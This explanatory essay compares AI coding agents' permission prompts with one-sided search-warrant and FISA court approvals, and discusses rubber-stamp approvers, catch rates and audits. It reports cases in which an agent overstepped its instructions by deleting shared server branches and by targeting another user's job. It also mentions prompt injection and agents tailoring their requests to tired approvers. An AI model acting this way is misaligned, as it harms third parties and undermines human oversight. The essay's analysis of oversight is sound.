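# One-sided permission requests and the rubber-stamp problem in AI agent oversight

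## One-sided requests and what an approval rate can show

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by editing files, running commands and contacting other services. Some of these actions can destroy work or expose secrets, so most agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found such requests in 15.

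A permission request, as used here, is a request to take one specific action, made before the action happens. The user who answers it normally hears only from the agent. Lawyers call a request *ex parte*, or one-sided, when the decision-maker hears only the party that makes it. The most familiar example is a police officer's application to a judge for a search warrant. The officer or agent is the requester, and the judge or user who allows or refuses the request is the approver. Neither procedure has a counter-party, someone whose task is to argue that the approver should refuse or narrow the request. Whether agents' requests need one is an open question, and much of the evidence comes from courts, which have handled one-sided requests for far longer than software has.

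### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers usually keep shared code in Git, a system that stores every version of a project. Each separate line of work is a *branch*, which can be stored on a programmer's own machine, the team's shared server, or both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. A user told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched a group of them, and issued a command to delete that group. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

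Now suppose that the agent has to ask the user first. Since August 2026, a second AI model has decided by default whether to approve actions in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, but users can still choose to decide for themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When users decide, Claude Code can read and search files freely but has to ask before it edits a file or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's documentation. Deleting branches takes a shell command, so the program stops and displays a prompt.

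Unless users investigate for themselves, they have only the prompt to go on, and it may contain little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, links 31 of them to uninformative prompts, which display a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a prompt to delete all branches that match a pattern shows the user the pattern, but not which colleagues own those branches or whether one of them holds work that exists nowhere else.

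The user can then approve the action once, refuse it or, on many prompts, approve it and tell Claude Code not to ask again. This last option extends the approval to later requests, permanently in that project directory for a shell command and until the session ends for file edits. The user can also attach a comment to the answer, such as "only the local ones". If the user approves, the command runs and deletes the branches from the server, and the colleagues who were using them find out afterwards.

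Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might make a dangerous request. The agent may be overeager and do more to reach the user's goal than the user would allow. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared branch for its own. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent read (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue an aim of its own, though Anthropic was not seeing this in practice when it published the list. The branch deletion looks like overeagerness or an honest mistake, and in neither case would the user see any sign of bad intent.

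A more informative prompt would help here, such as one that lists every matching branch with its owner and the date of its last change and leaves the user to draw the conclusion. An automatic reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the action in the user's place, could compare the command with the instruction without taking a side. A counter-party would argue for refusal on the grounds that the instruction never mentioned the server, the deletion is hard to undo, and the work may belong to other people.

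### The same steps before a judge

A warrant application works in much the same way. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studies Utah's electronic system. The officer picks a template and fills in the facts, the place, the items sought and the officer's own qualifications. This produces an affidavit, a written statement under oath. In some districts a prosecutor commonly checks it first. The system alerts the judge on call, who opens the document and either signs the warrant or refuses and gives a reason. The officer can revise a refused application and resubmit it.

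The judge applies the standard of probable cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026) describes this as a "fair probability" that the police will find the materials in the place they want to search, which can be less than an even chance. Judges disagree about how high the probability must be. In a 1982 survey of 166 judges, cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, the percentages they gave averaged about 45 and ranged from 10 to 90.

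When police ask a judge for a warrant to search a home, nobody speaks for the person who lives there. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this secrecy because a warning would give the target time to destroy evidence. It also conceded that a one-sided inquiry is "likely to be less vigorous", since the judge has no access to facts that might contradict the officer. Partly for that reason, the Court allowed defendants to challenge the warrant after the search. A defendant gets a hearing by making a substantial showing that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, and was not just careless, provided that the affidavit would fail without the false part.

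This later check is weak in practice. Courts give "great deference" to the first judge's finding, and they can admit evidence from a defective warrant if the officer relied on it in good faith. In an older study of 7,500 cases in nine counties, defendants got physical evidence excluded in 0.69% of them. Judges also seldom learn whether a search they authorised found anything.

| | Search warrant | Coding agent's request |
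|---|---|---|
| Who is absent | The person whose home, phone or records the police want to search | Colleagues, customers and others who depend on the same server or data |
| Who bears the harm | That person, and others at the address | The user, and often the absent third parties |
| What standard applies | Probable cause | None in common; each user weighs risk, scope and fit with the task |
| Later challenge | A motion to exclude the evidence, which rarely succeeds | No set procedure; a backup may allow repair |
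| Number and time | A few hundred per judge in almost three years in Utah, with a median review of three minutes | Dozens or hundreds per user per day, often with seconds for each |

The secrecy argument does not apply to software, because asking a colleague whether she still needs a branch gives her no chance to destroy evidence. She isn't consulted because that would take time and there are so many requests. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained of having to click something every ten seconds. The agent's requests therefore lack a counter-party for practical reasons, and these can change.

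Another difference is that a judge loses nothing personally from a bad search, while the user of a coding agent is often the one harmed by a bad approval. Someone whose own files may vanish has a reason to check requests carefully. Of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permissions, 69% said they were less likely to grant a request to delete files, and 23% said they would never grant one. But the user also set the task and wants it finished, and in that respect resembles the officer's supervisor more than a neutral judge.

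Users' self-interest doesn't protect other people either. Another case in Anthropic's log began with the instruction "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name, and tried to delete it, although it could have been somebody else's. A user may well approve a request to delete such a job in good faith, and the person who would object doesn't know about the request.

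### What makes an approver a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is an approver whose decision hardly depends on whether the request deserves approval. Critics of courts and of software prompts both use the term, usually because of a high approval rate, the share of requests that the approver allows. But a high rate doesn't by itself show that the approver is a rubber stamp, because an excellent approver would also allow nearly everything if nearly every request deserved it.

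The catch rate, *c*, is the share of requests deserving refusal that the approver refuses. The wrongful refusal rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable requests that the approver refuses. (Engineers who test automatic reviewers often report these as a false-negative rate, which is 1 − *c*, and a false-positive rate, which is *f*.) For a rubber stamp, *c* and *f* are about equal. Someone who approves everything has *c* = *f* = 0. Someone who tosses a coin has *c* = *f* = 0.5 and refuses half of all requests, but is as likely to refuse an acceptable request as one that deserves refusal.

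Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, in the sense that they deserve refusal. The refusals then consist of the bad requests that the approver catches, *bc*, and the acceptable ones that the approver turns away, (1 − *b*)*f*. Everything else goes through:

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

Take 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad, so that *b* = 0.03.

| Approver | *c* | *f* | Requests approved | Bad requests let through | Acceptable requests refused |
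|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 970 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 30 at random | 3% | 3% | 970 | about 29 | about 29 |
| Refuses 30 acceptable ones in error | 0% | 3.1% | 970 | 30 | 30 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 30 | 0 |

The first three approvers all approve 97% of requests. One stops every bad request, another stops about one in thirty, and the third stops none. Claude Code users happen to approve the same share of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes the figure as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone can't establish it.

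An approval rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate if *b* is known. If 5% of requests were bad and the approver refused only 3% of all requests, then the approver caught at most three in five of the bad ones. But *b* is usually unknown. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true baseline for the share of warrant applications that meet the standard. To get one, they would have had to judge every affidavit themselves, with errors of their own, and they did not have the texts of the refused ones. When bad requests are rare, the approval rate also changes very little with the quality of review. If one request in a thousand is bad, an approver who improves from catching none of the bad requests to catching all of them lowers the rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

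The approval rate also depends on what one counts. The same Utah records give 90%, 93% or 98%, depending on how one treats applications that officers withdrew or resubmitted. With coding agents, the count changes whenever a user clicks "don't ask again", because routine commands stop producing prompts and the remaining requests are riskier on average. The statistics also count a warrant as approved when the judge did useful work by narrowing it before signing.

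Even *c* can vary for the same approver. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards on the same coding agent. Guard A asks the human five times. Guard B asks about hundreds of routine actions, and by the three-hundredth the human is tired and ready to keep clicking. A malicious action late in the series then gets through, so Guard B produces a worse result despite nominally providing more oversight.

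### Telling a careful approver from a careless one

The most direct method is to plant a request that any careful approver would refuse and record whether they refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded the tester's answer. Because the experimenters know which request is bad, they can measure *c* without knowing *b*. But the result holds only for bad requests like the planted one. A command that would wipe a disk is easier to recognise than a pattern that happens to match a colleague's branch. The method would be awkward to use in courts, because an officer would have to swear to the contents of a realistic warrant application.

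Audits review real requests after they have been decided. In the example above, an auditor who reads the perfect approver's 970 approvals finds no bad ones, while about 3% of the random refuser's are bad. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly drawn approved warrants and judged that several rested on very weak grounds. A sample of that size from the random refuser's approvals would contain about seven bad ones. An auditor could tell the two approvers apart much faster from their refusals, because all 30 of the perfect approver's were deserved, compared with about one of the random refuser's 30. Utah's agencies do not keep refused affidavits for long, so this more informative evidence is missing.

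An auditor who reads only what the approver read can detect careless reading but not a misleading request. If the officer left out a fact, or the prompt didn't mention whose branches the agent would delete, the file looks as sound to the auditor as it did to the approver. To detect the omission, the auditor needs information from elsewhere, such as what the search found or what the colleague says about the missing branch.

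Differences in approval rates between approvers are an easier clue to obtain. Utah's judges review warrants in shifts, and within one district some approve nearly every application while others approve fewer than 80%. De Figueiredo and colleagues take these gaps as evidence that the average judge is not simply rubber-stamping. This inference depends on their assumption that judges don't refuse at random, since random refusals at different rates would also produce gaps. By the formula, if judges see the same mix of requests and 3% are bad, differences in catch rate can explain at most three points of a twenty-point gap. The rest must come from strict judges wrongly refusing applications or counting far more than 3% of them as bad. Either way, the gap shows that some judges are getting many cases wrong, but it doesn't show which judges.

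Review time is the easiest thing to record, but it is mainly useful for identifying reviews that were too short. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so an affidavit of 1,000 words takes an ordinary reader over four minutes. A judge can go faster by skipping standard passages, but can't properly read the facts in a few seconds. A long interval proves little, because the judge may have opened the document and gone to do something else. Review time is even less informative for coding agents, because a user can read a one-line command in two seconds and still not know what it does.

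When a user answers hundreds of prompts, their acceptance rate can also be compared over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how that rate shifts with fatigue. A rate that climbs through the afternoon while the work stays much the same suggests that *c* is falling.

### When requesters expect a refusal

So far *b* has been fixed, but requesters can change it. Police officers gain nothing from an application that the judge will reject, and de Figueiredo and colleagues point out that officers who expect real scrutiny will tend to apply only when they have a plausible case. Strict and lax judges then both approve nearly all the applications they receive. The strict judge receives few bad ones, while the lax judge receives more and approves nearly all of those as well.

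Two judges can have nearly the same approval rate even when one approves far more bad applications, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a strict judge catches 90% of bad applications, and that officers, knowing this, submit only 5 bad ones in every 1,000. Suppose that a lax judge catches 10% and receives 50 bad ones in every 1,000. If neither ever refuses an acceptable application, the strict judge approves 99.55% of all applications and the lax judge approves 99.5%. In every 2,000 applications, the strict judge approves 1 bad one and the lax judge approves 90.

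Officers can also avoid strict judges. Several Utah officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they had held back an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. This raises the approval rate without improving the applications, and it makes comparisons between judges unreliable, because the lenient ones then receive weaker applications on average.

How much of this applies to AI agents depends on why the request is bad. Anticipating a refusal filters out only the requests that the requester can recognise as likely to fail. An agent that has misread "clean up old branches" has no reason to hold the command back, however strict the user is. An attacker who controls the agent through a prompt injection has an incentive to consider the approver, and will word the request to get it approved. Agents may also adapt in subtler ways. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests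 checking whether an agent's output grows more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of tiredness.

Anticipation also complicates judging a counter-party by comparing approval rates before and after it arrives. If officers drop their weakest applications once a lawyer can oppose them, the approval rate can stay level or even rise while fewer bad searches take place. A fall in the rate is just as ambiguous, because an opponent who makes the approver nervous about every application will raise *f* along with *c*.

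## Search warrants: how often and how fast judges approve

Utah's judges take turns reviewing search warrants, in shifts that last a week, two weeks or a month depending on the district. The judge on call also handles arrest warrants, protective orders, first court appearances and bail, and some of these requests arrive late at night. The judge has to check that there is probable cause and that the warrant describes narrowly enough what the police may search and take. Evidence that a house contains a large stolen television, for example, does not justify a search of small drawers.

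De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained the records of 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers filed between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges reviewed them. The software records, to the second, when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides it. The researchers know of no other state that records the opening time. Without it, nobody can tell whether a judge spent an hour reading an application or took an hour to open it.

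### Why the article gives both 91% and 93%

Judges approved 89.90% of applications on the first submission and refused 6.19%. Officers withdrew the remaining 3.91%. The article removes withdrawals from the count in two different ways, so its first-round approval rate appears as both 91% and 93%:

- Leaving out every application that an officer withdrew in the first round gives 89.90 ÷ 96.09, or 93.6%.
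- Officers resubmitted most of those, and only 1.23% of all applications ended as withdrawals. Leaving out just this 1.23% gives 89.90 ÷ 98.77, or 91.0%.

The 98% of applications that judges approved in the end also excludes the 1.23%. With them, the figure is 97%.

The paper leaves out withdrawn applications because no judge decided them, and it describes them as withdrawn before the judge could review them. But its table of review times suggests that judges may have had time to review many of them. Half had been open for more than six and a half minutes, longer than most of the applications that judges approved. Some officers may have withdrawn because the judge had found a problem, which would in effect be a refusal. The paper concedes that judges would probably have refused most of the withdrawn applications. If so, judges would have turned away nearly 10% of first submissions, not 6%.

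Officers eventually won approval for about seven in ten of the applications that judges refused the first time. They submitted one application seventeen times. Some officers may have added a fact that the judge had found missing, but the refused versions were not available to check this.

### Three minutes per application

The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds. The median was 2:50 for approvals and 6:54 for refusals, and judges gave one approval in ten within 57 seconds. De Figueiredo and colleagues take the gap between approvals and refusals as a sign that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. If judges worked through a list of legal requirements, refusals should be quicker, because a judge can refuse as soon as one requirement is missing but has to check them all to approve. Part of the gap may be clerical, however, because a judge who refuses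 has to give a reason, while the software fills in most of an approved warrant.

The median approved affidavit had 979 words, and about half of a typical affidavit set out the facts of the case. Judges took hardly any longer to approve longer affidavits. The correlation between length and time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. This probably understates how much extra time judges spent on longer affidavits, because a few documents that stayed open for hours can hide a pattern in the rest. With controls for the judge's background, the district, the time and the type of warrant, every 600 extra words went with about one extra minute. Even so, 600 words a minute is roughly the speed at which people scan a text for a particular word. The study concludes that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

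Judges and academics who saw early results offered several innocent explanations. Many applications ask for a blood test from a suspected drunk driver, and these are short, urgent and nearly identical. Officers who investigate a group of suspects may file almost the same affidavit for each of them. A judge who has already refused an application may need to check only the part that was wrong. The authors removed each kind in turn:

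| Approvals counted | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drunk-driving cases | 3:11 |
| Without affidavits at least 90% similar to another | 2:38 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |

None of these explanations accounts for much of the speed. Judges might have been skipping the standard passages and the officer's list of qualifications, so another comparison used only the factual part of each affidavit. Many reviews were still too short for the judge to have read all the facts, even at 650 words a minute.

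Review time depends more on the judge than on any of these factors. Twenty judges had a median review time of two minutes or less, and a few had a median of about one minute. In one district, the slowest judge typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest.

### Evidence that judges do refuse

Judges refuse 6% of first submissions, and De Figueiredo and colleagues take this as a sign that judges read closely enough to find at least some weak applications. The gap of about twenty percentage points between the strictest and most lenient judges in a district also suggests this. Most judges refuse at least 4% or 5%, so the few who refuse almost none look careless.

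The rates for individual judges are less certain than the overall ones. The records did not name the judge who refused an application, so de Figueiredo and colleagues inferred from the approvals who had been on call and assigned the refusals to that judge. They know this was sometimes wrong, and they had to leave out two of the eight districts because the shifts there were too irregular. Such errors could shift a judge's rate, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of twenty points.

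Judges who had been prosecutors were less likely than others to approve a warrant, with odds about 0.7 times as high after controls. The authors had expected the reverse. They suggest that experience with applications, and with later challenges to them, may change how a judge reviews them, though the data can't show that experience was the cause. If that is right, an approver can become stricter by learning how requests go wrong, even when no one argues the other side.

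### Defects that judges missed

Most of the 231 approved applications that the researchers read closely were sound, as they had expected. In one of the weak ones, officers had stopped a car, found a stolen gun under the passenger's seat and asked for DNA swabs from two suspects. They may have wanted to compare the DNA with traces on the gun, but the application did not include that reason. In another, an officer had traced a child abuse video to an internet subscriber and asked to search everyone who lived at the address. The only evidence he offered for searching the other residents was his experience of such cases.

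Judges approved 1,863 warrant applications in a minute or less, not counting drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. In a random sample of 40, some were short enough to justify the speed. One contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts in support of a night-time no-knock raid, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds. Reading it in full would have required reading about 3,500 words a minute.

Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a search of a phone, apparently in a drug case. The officer, or possibly the software, had filled in the form incorrectly. The field for the premises contained "a rose gold iPhone", and the field for the items contained its messages and photos. Four sentences of facts at the end named a person, but the judge seems to have let the software copy the faulty fields into the warrant. The warrant therefore authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case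 and broken screen protector", without identifying the owner. As written, it covered any phone that fitted the description, though the mistake probably did no harm because the officer knew which phone was meant.

These examples show that judges miss defects but not how often, because the authors give no exact count of the weak warrants.

### What the figures mean, and the judiciary's reply

Some lawyers, judges and police officers who heard the results thought the system was working as it should, because probable cause is a low standard, officers know what judges want, and an experienced judge can find the relevant passage quickly. Others, including some judges and officers, saw the results as proof that the system was broken. The researchers have no baseline for approvals or review times, but they think judges probably stop the worst applications, though many work too fast to catch subtler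 faults. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in December 2025, found their concerns persuasive despite the missing baseline and thought that other states probably have the same problems.

The Utah judiciary rejected the findings in April 2026. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out inaccurate data and methodological problems almost a year before publication, and that the authors had chosen not to make its suggested corrections. Its own data showed an average of about 12 minutes per warrant.

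That average conflicts with the study less than it seems to. The study's three-minute figure is a median, which a few very long reviews hardly affect, though they can raise an average a great deal. The study's own average was about 9 minutes excluding 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours, and almost 23 minutes including them. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported a similar pattern in an earlier set of Utah records, where the average was about eight minutes although judges had approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three. Judges could therefore average 12 minutes and still approve thousands of warrants in under a minute.

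The complaint about inaccurate data could matter more, but the quoted statement does not specify the errors. De Figueiredo and colleagues discuss one possible error. Some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that their version of the data would probably not have shown it.

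The courts had made a different argument in 2019, when they responded to an earlier proposal about warrant review by saying there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's constitutional rights (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). But such evidence would rarely emerge. In the older nine-county study of criminal cases, defendants asked courts to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases, and people whom police search but never charge have no trial at which to ask.

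Judges were already deciding warrant applications this quickly when officers usually brought them in person. Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter's *The Search Warrant Process*, whose full version appeared in 1985, covered seven American cities. De Figueiredo and colleagues report that the researchers watched 84 proceedings, which lasted a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds, with about 65% taking two and a half minutes or less. A judge in the same room can ask the officer questions, so these times aren't quite comparable with time spent on a document. Still, the judges of 1980 were no slower than Utah's, and they also seldom refused.

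### Waiting for another judge

The Utah officers who described waiting for a more favourable judge said they did so often. De Figueiredo and colleagues found strong signs of this judge shopping in the records around shift changes, but left the details for later work. Van Duizend and his co-authors had already found the practice in the 1980s.

An officer can also try again after a refusal. De Figueiredo and colleagues found a Utah case in which an officer unsuccessfully submitted the same application during three successive shifts. The same judge may have reviewed it each time, since officers sometimes return to a judge who knows the case. After a judge in California refused a warrant to search an arrested man's phone, the federal government neither appealed nor asked the judge to reconsider, according to a court decision published by FindLaw. Instead, it took the phone to another district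 and filed a substantially similar application there.

Judge shopping lowers the standard to that of the most lenient judge an officer can conveniently reach. A single strict judge is no safeguard, because the officer can wait a week for a different one. In an ordinary lawsuit the other side can complain about this, but the target of a warrant does not know about the application. Utah's software tells the judge whether someone has already viewed an affidavit, which helps against repeat submissions but not against an officer who waits before filing for the first time.

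### Audits or an opponent

None of the reforms that de Figueiredo and colleagues propose would add an opposing lawyer before the decision. The researchers suggest having prosecutors or police chiefs check the riskiest applications, and using more judges or specialised reviewers. Their cheapest idea is to audit judges at random. A second judge could review all of a colleague's decisions live during a certain hour. Or judges could review a sample of old decisions with police, prosecutors and defence lawyers, so that the absent side's view is at least heard afterwards.

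They would also give judges feedback on their own review times and on what the searches found. They suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend, and the judges they spoke to were shocked that anyone could review a warrant in under a minute. They are sceptical of a compulsory minimum time because it would delay the officer without ensuring that the judge reads the warrant.

The evidence for audits comes from settings other than warrants. In tax experiments, the threat of an outside check made people put more effort into their returns. Showing people how they compare with their peers has changed how often they vote and how much electricity they use. There appears to be no such experiment on judges, so the size of the effect on warrants is a guess.

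Auditing a sample of decisions would take less time than having a lawyer oppose every application. In 2019, Utah's officers filed about 37 applications a day. If a lawyer spent half an hour opposing each one, this would take more than 18 hours of work a day, and every officer would have to wait. An auditor who spent half an hour on each of a random 5% would need less than an hour a day. As long as judges cannot predict which decisions the auditor will pick, they have a reason to be careful with all of them. A company could audit its employees' answers to coding agents in the same way, and it could keep records of refused requests, which Utah discards. However, an audit comes too late for people whose homes the police have already searched.

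Most of these defects were visible in the document. A judge with ten minutes could have noticed that the iPhone warrant named no owner, and a simple program could have caught the omission by checking the form for a name or address. Checks like these take less effort than bringing in an opponent to find the same errors.

False statements are harder to catch. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down Breonna Taylor's door and killed her. According to reports that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, the judge had signed five no-knock warrants in twelve minutes, and investigators later found that officers had lied to get the one for her home. A slower judge might have seen that the affidavit gave little reason to enter without knocking. But even someone arguing against the warrant would have needed to question the officer or see the investigation file to find the lie.

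## The US surveillance court: approval figures and undetected errors

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, usually called the FISA court after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, works in secret and gives each request far more attention than a Utah judge on call can. When the government wants to wiretap or search a suspected spy or terrorist under that law, a judge has to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An order against a US citizen or permanent resident lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it. As with a search warrant, the judge normally hears only from the government.

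### From draft to order

Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge at the time, described the procedure in two letters to Congress. The government must submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision, except in emergencies or with the court's permission. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the draft, often telephones the government's lawyers with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses. The judge on duty that week reads both documents and forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes to the government.

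The government can then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. If it files, the judge can attach conditions, such as a shorter period or a requirement to report back. The court keeps the staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes so whoever considers a renewal can see the previous judge's concerns.

Part of the staff lawyer's job is to look for flaws, but the lawyer is not assigned to argue for refusal, and all the facts come from the government. The procedure gives the court a better-informed approver who has days instead of minutes to spend on a request.

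### Two counts of the same year

In a letter to Congress, the Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified the orders in eight of those cases. The letter also gives figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which show that the court modified or denied far more applications. Of 257 applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

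The department counts only signed, final applications. By the time it files one, it usually knows what the judge will accept. The Administrative Office also counts changes the court prompted at the draft stage, and drafts the government abandoned after learning the judge would not grant them. The department filed 254 final applications, including four for physical searches alone. That is three fewer than the Administrative Office's total, so the three full denials were probably abandoned drafts.

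| | Final filings for electronic surveillance, 2025 | Administrative Office's count, 2025 | Administrative Office's count, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 250 | 257 | 308 |
| Granted as proposed | 242 (97%) | 157 (61%) | 228 (74%) |
| Modified | 8 (3%) | 82 (32%) | 64 (21%) |
| Denied in part | No separate count | 15 (6%) | 15 (5%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) | 0 |

(One application from 2024 was still pending at the end of that year. The figures leave out other kinds of request, such as the broad programmes that the court reviews under Section 702 of the law.)

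The approval rate for 2025 is therefore 100% by the department's count. By the Administrative Office's count, it is 99% if every order short of a full denial counts as an approval, and 61% if only unchanged orders count.

The Administrative Office counts an order as modified if the court changed the description of a target, shortened the surveillance, tightened the rules on handling the information, or added a reporting requirement, however slight the change. The share of modified orders rose from 21% to 32% in a year, but the figures don't show why. Judges may have become stricter, or the drafts may have become worse. A single new reporting requirement, repeated in dozens of similar orders, would also raise the share.

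The Administrative Office does not count changes to the application itself. If the court's questions lead the government to add facts supporting probable cause but the proposed order stays the same, the Office reports the application as granted without modification. Walton, using a broader measure, found that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters between July and September 2013, either to the information the government provided or to the powers it received. He acknowledged that it can be a judgment call whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it.

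Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told the technology magazine CIO that such data were "practically useless" without a deeper sense of what the court was pushing back on. He is right that a percentage can't distinguish a corrected account number from a serious challenge to the evidence. The figures do make it hard to call the court a rubber stamp in the ordinary sense, because its staff and judges evidently read the drafts and bargain over them. But they don't show whether this review catches applications that misstate or omit facts.

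### The Carter Page applications

In 2016 the FBI was investigating whether people around Donald Trump's presidential campaign, including Carter Page, a campaign adviser, were coordinating with the Russian government. The FBI considered applying for surveillance of Page in August, but government lawyers wanted more evidence. On 19 September the investigators received reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer hired by the research firm Fusion GPS to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The reports alleged that Page had secretly met two powerful Russians and was a go-between in a conspiracy between Russia and the campaign.

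The FBI relied on these claims about Page although it had nothing to corroborate them. Four different judges approved the first application and three renewals, which allowed about eleven months of surveillance. These details come from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019).

The government submitted its first draft on 20 October 2016, and the court's legal adviser raised four points the same day. He asked what other information Steele had provided and how Steele came to have a network of sources. He also asked how the FBI knew that Page used a particular email account, and the government corrected an error in its description of the evidence. Finally, he asked about something else that Page supposedly used. The FBI's information about it was rather old, so the FBI removed the item instead of delaying the application. The next day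 the chief judge signed the government's proposed orders unchanged, without a hearing.

These questions show that the adviser had read the draft closely, but none exposed its most serious defects. To find those, the Inspector General's staff reviewed more than a million documents, interviewed over 100 witnesses, and compared the applications with what the FBI knew when it filed them. They found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

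Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013, and had told it about his meetings with a Russian intelligence officer. The FBI cited his contacts with the same officer as grounds for suspicion, but didn't mention that he had reported them. It also left out that Page had told an FBI informant, in a recorded conversation, that he had never met the two Russians in Steele's reports. The FBI quoted a different part of that conversation, in which he seemed to suggest that Russians would fund a think tank for him.

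The FBI described Steele's earlier reporting as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". According to the agent who had handled Steele, most of it was uncorroborated and none of it had been used in criminal proceedings. Steele had warned the FBI that one of his key sources was a "boaster" who might embellish. In a January 2017 interview with the FBI, Steele's main source contradicted important parts of the reports. In the later renewals, the FBI told the court that this person was "truthful and cooperative" but not what the source had said. Even the Justice Department misunderstood the interview, and in July 2018 it cited the interview to the court as support for Steele.

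The Inspector General found no evidence that the agents who helped prepare the applications had intended to mislead, but he also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. He did not speculate about whether the judges would have refused the applications if they had known the facts. The review therefore shows that the court relied on a misleading file, but not that a correct one would have changed its decision.

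### Lawyers who asked the right questions

Several people in the government had doubts about the first application. The most persistent was Stuart Evans, a senior official overseeing the Justice Department lawyers who write these applications. In October 2016 he asked whether Steele had links to a rival campaign. The draft did not mention any such links, although the investigators suspected that Steele was doing political research. After several days of questions, the lawyers added a footnote in which the FBI speculated that Steele's client wanted information to discredit Trump's campaign. Evans's questions brought important information about the source to the court, although he had no special access to the evidence.

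Evans also argued that the surveillance was a bad idea even if it was legal, because Page knew from the news that the FBI was investigating him and was unlikely to say anything incriminating on the phone. The FBI's leaders listened and went ahead. Evans came close to being a counter-party, but he made this argument to other officials and had no authority over the FBI's decision.

Another of Evans's questions made the application less accurate. An early draft stated that Steele was probably the source of a news article about Page, and he asked whether this pointed to bias. In the next version, the FBI stated that it did not believe Steele had given the information directly to the press. The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had asked Steele. The FBI reasoned that Steele had shared his findings only with the FBI and his client, but a document in its files showed that he had also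 given them to the State Department.

In September 2016, the lawyer who drafted the application asked whether Page had been a source for the other agency. The FBI agent on the case replied that the relationship was old and fell outside the scope of the application, and the lawyer left it out. A memorandum that the FBI had received in August showed that both claims were wrong. When the question came up again in 2017, an FBI lawyer altered an email from the other agency by inserting the words "not a source". The agent who swore to the final renewal relied on the altered version.

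The FBI's formal fact check also failed. Under the Woods Procedures, an agent has to keep a document supporting every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor has to check them all. In Page's case, the supervisor looked for the passages the agent had highlighted and did not necessarily read the rest. The agent had filed one document as proof that Page did not deny meeting the two Russians, but the document recorded his denial.

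### Twenty-nine other applications

The Page investigation was politically sensitive and unusually prominent, so its errors might have been exceptional. To find out, the Inspector General examined 29 other applications from eight FBI offices for surveillance or searches of U.S. persons between 2014 and 2019. He published early results in March 2020 and the full report, *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2021), eighteen months later.

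The auditors compared each statement in an application with the documents in its supporting file. For four applications, the FBI could not find the original file. In each of the other 25, the auditors found apparent errors or statements without adequate support, about 20 per application on average. The FBI's lawyers then checked all 29 applications against its wider records. The department reported 209 errors in 27 applications to the court. In another 209 instances, the supporting file was inadequate, but the FBI found the evidence elsewhere.

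The department considered four of the 209 errors material, meaning that they could have influenced the finding of probable cause:

- The FBI reported that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but not that, according to the evidence, he or she had done so to provoke the police.
- It described a target as a supporter of a particular group, when the document showed support for a cause.
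- It gave a date on which a target was using a financial account, although some of the evidence was several years older.
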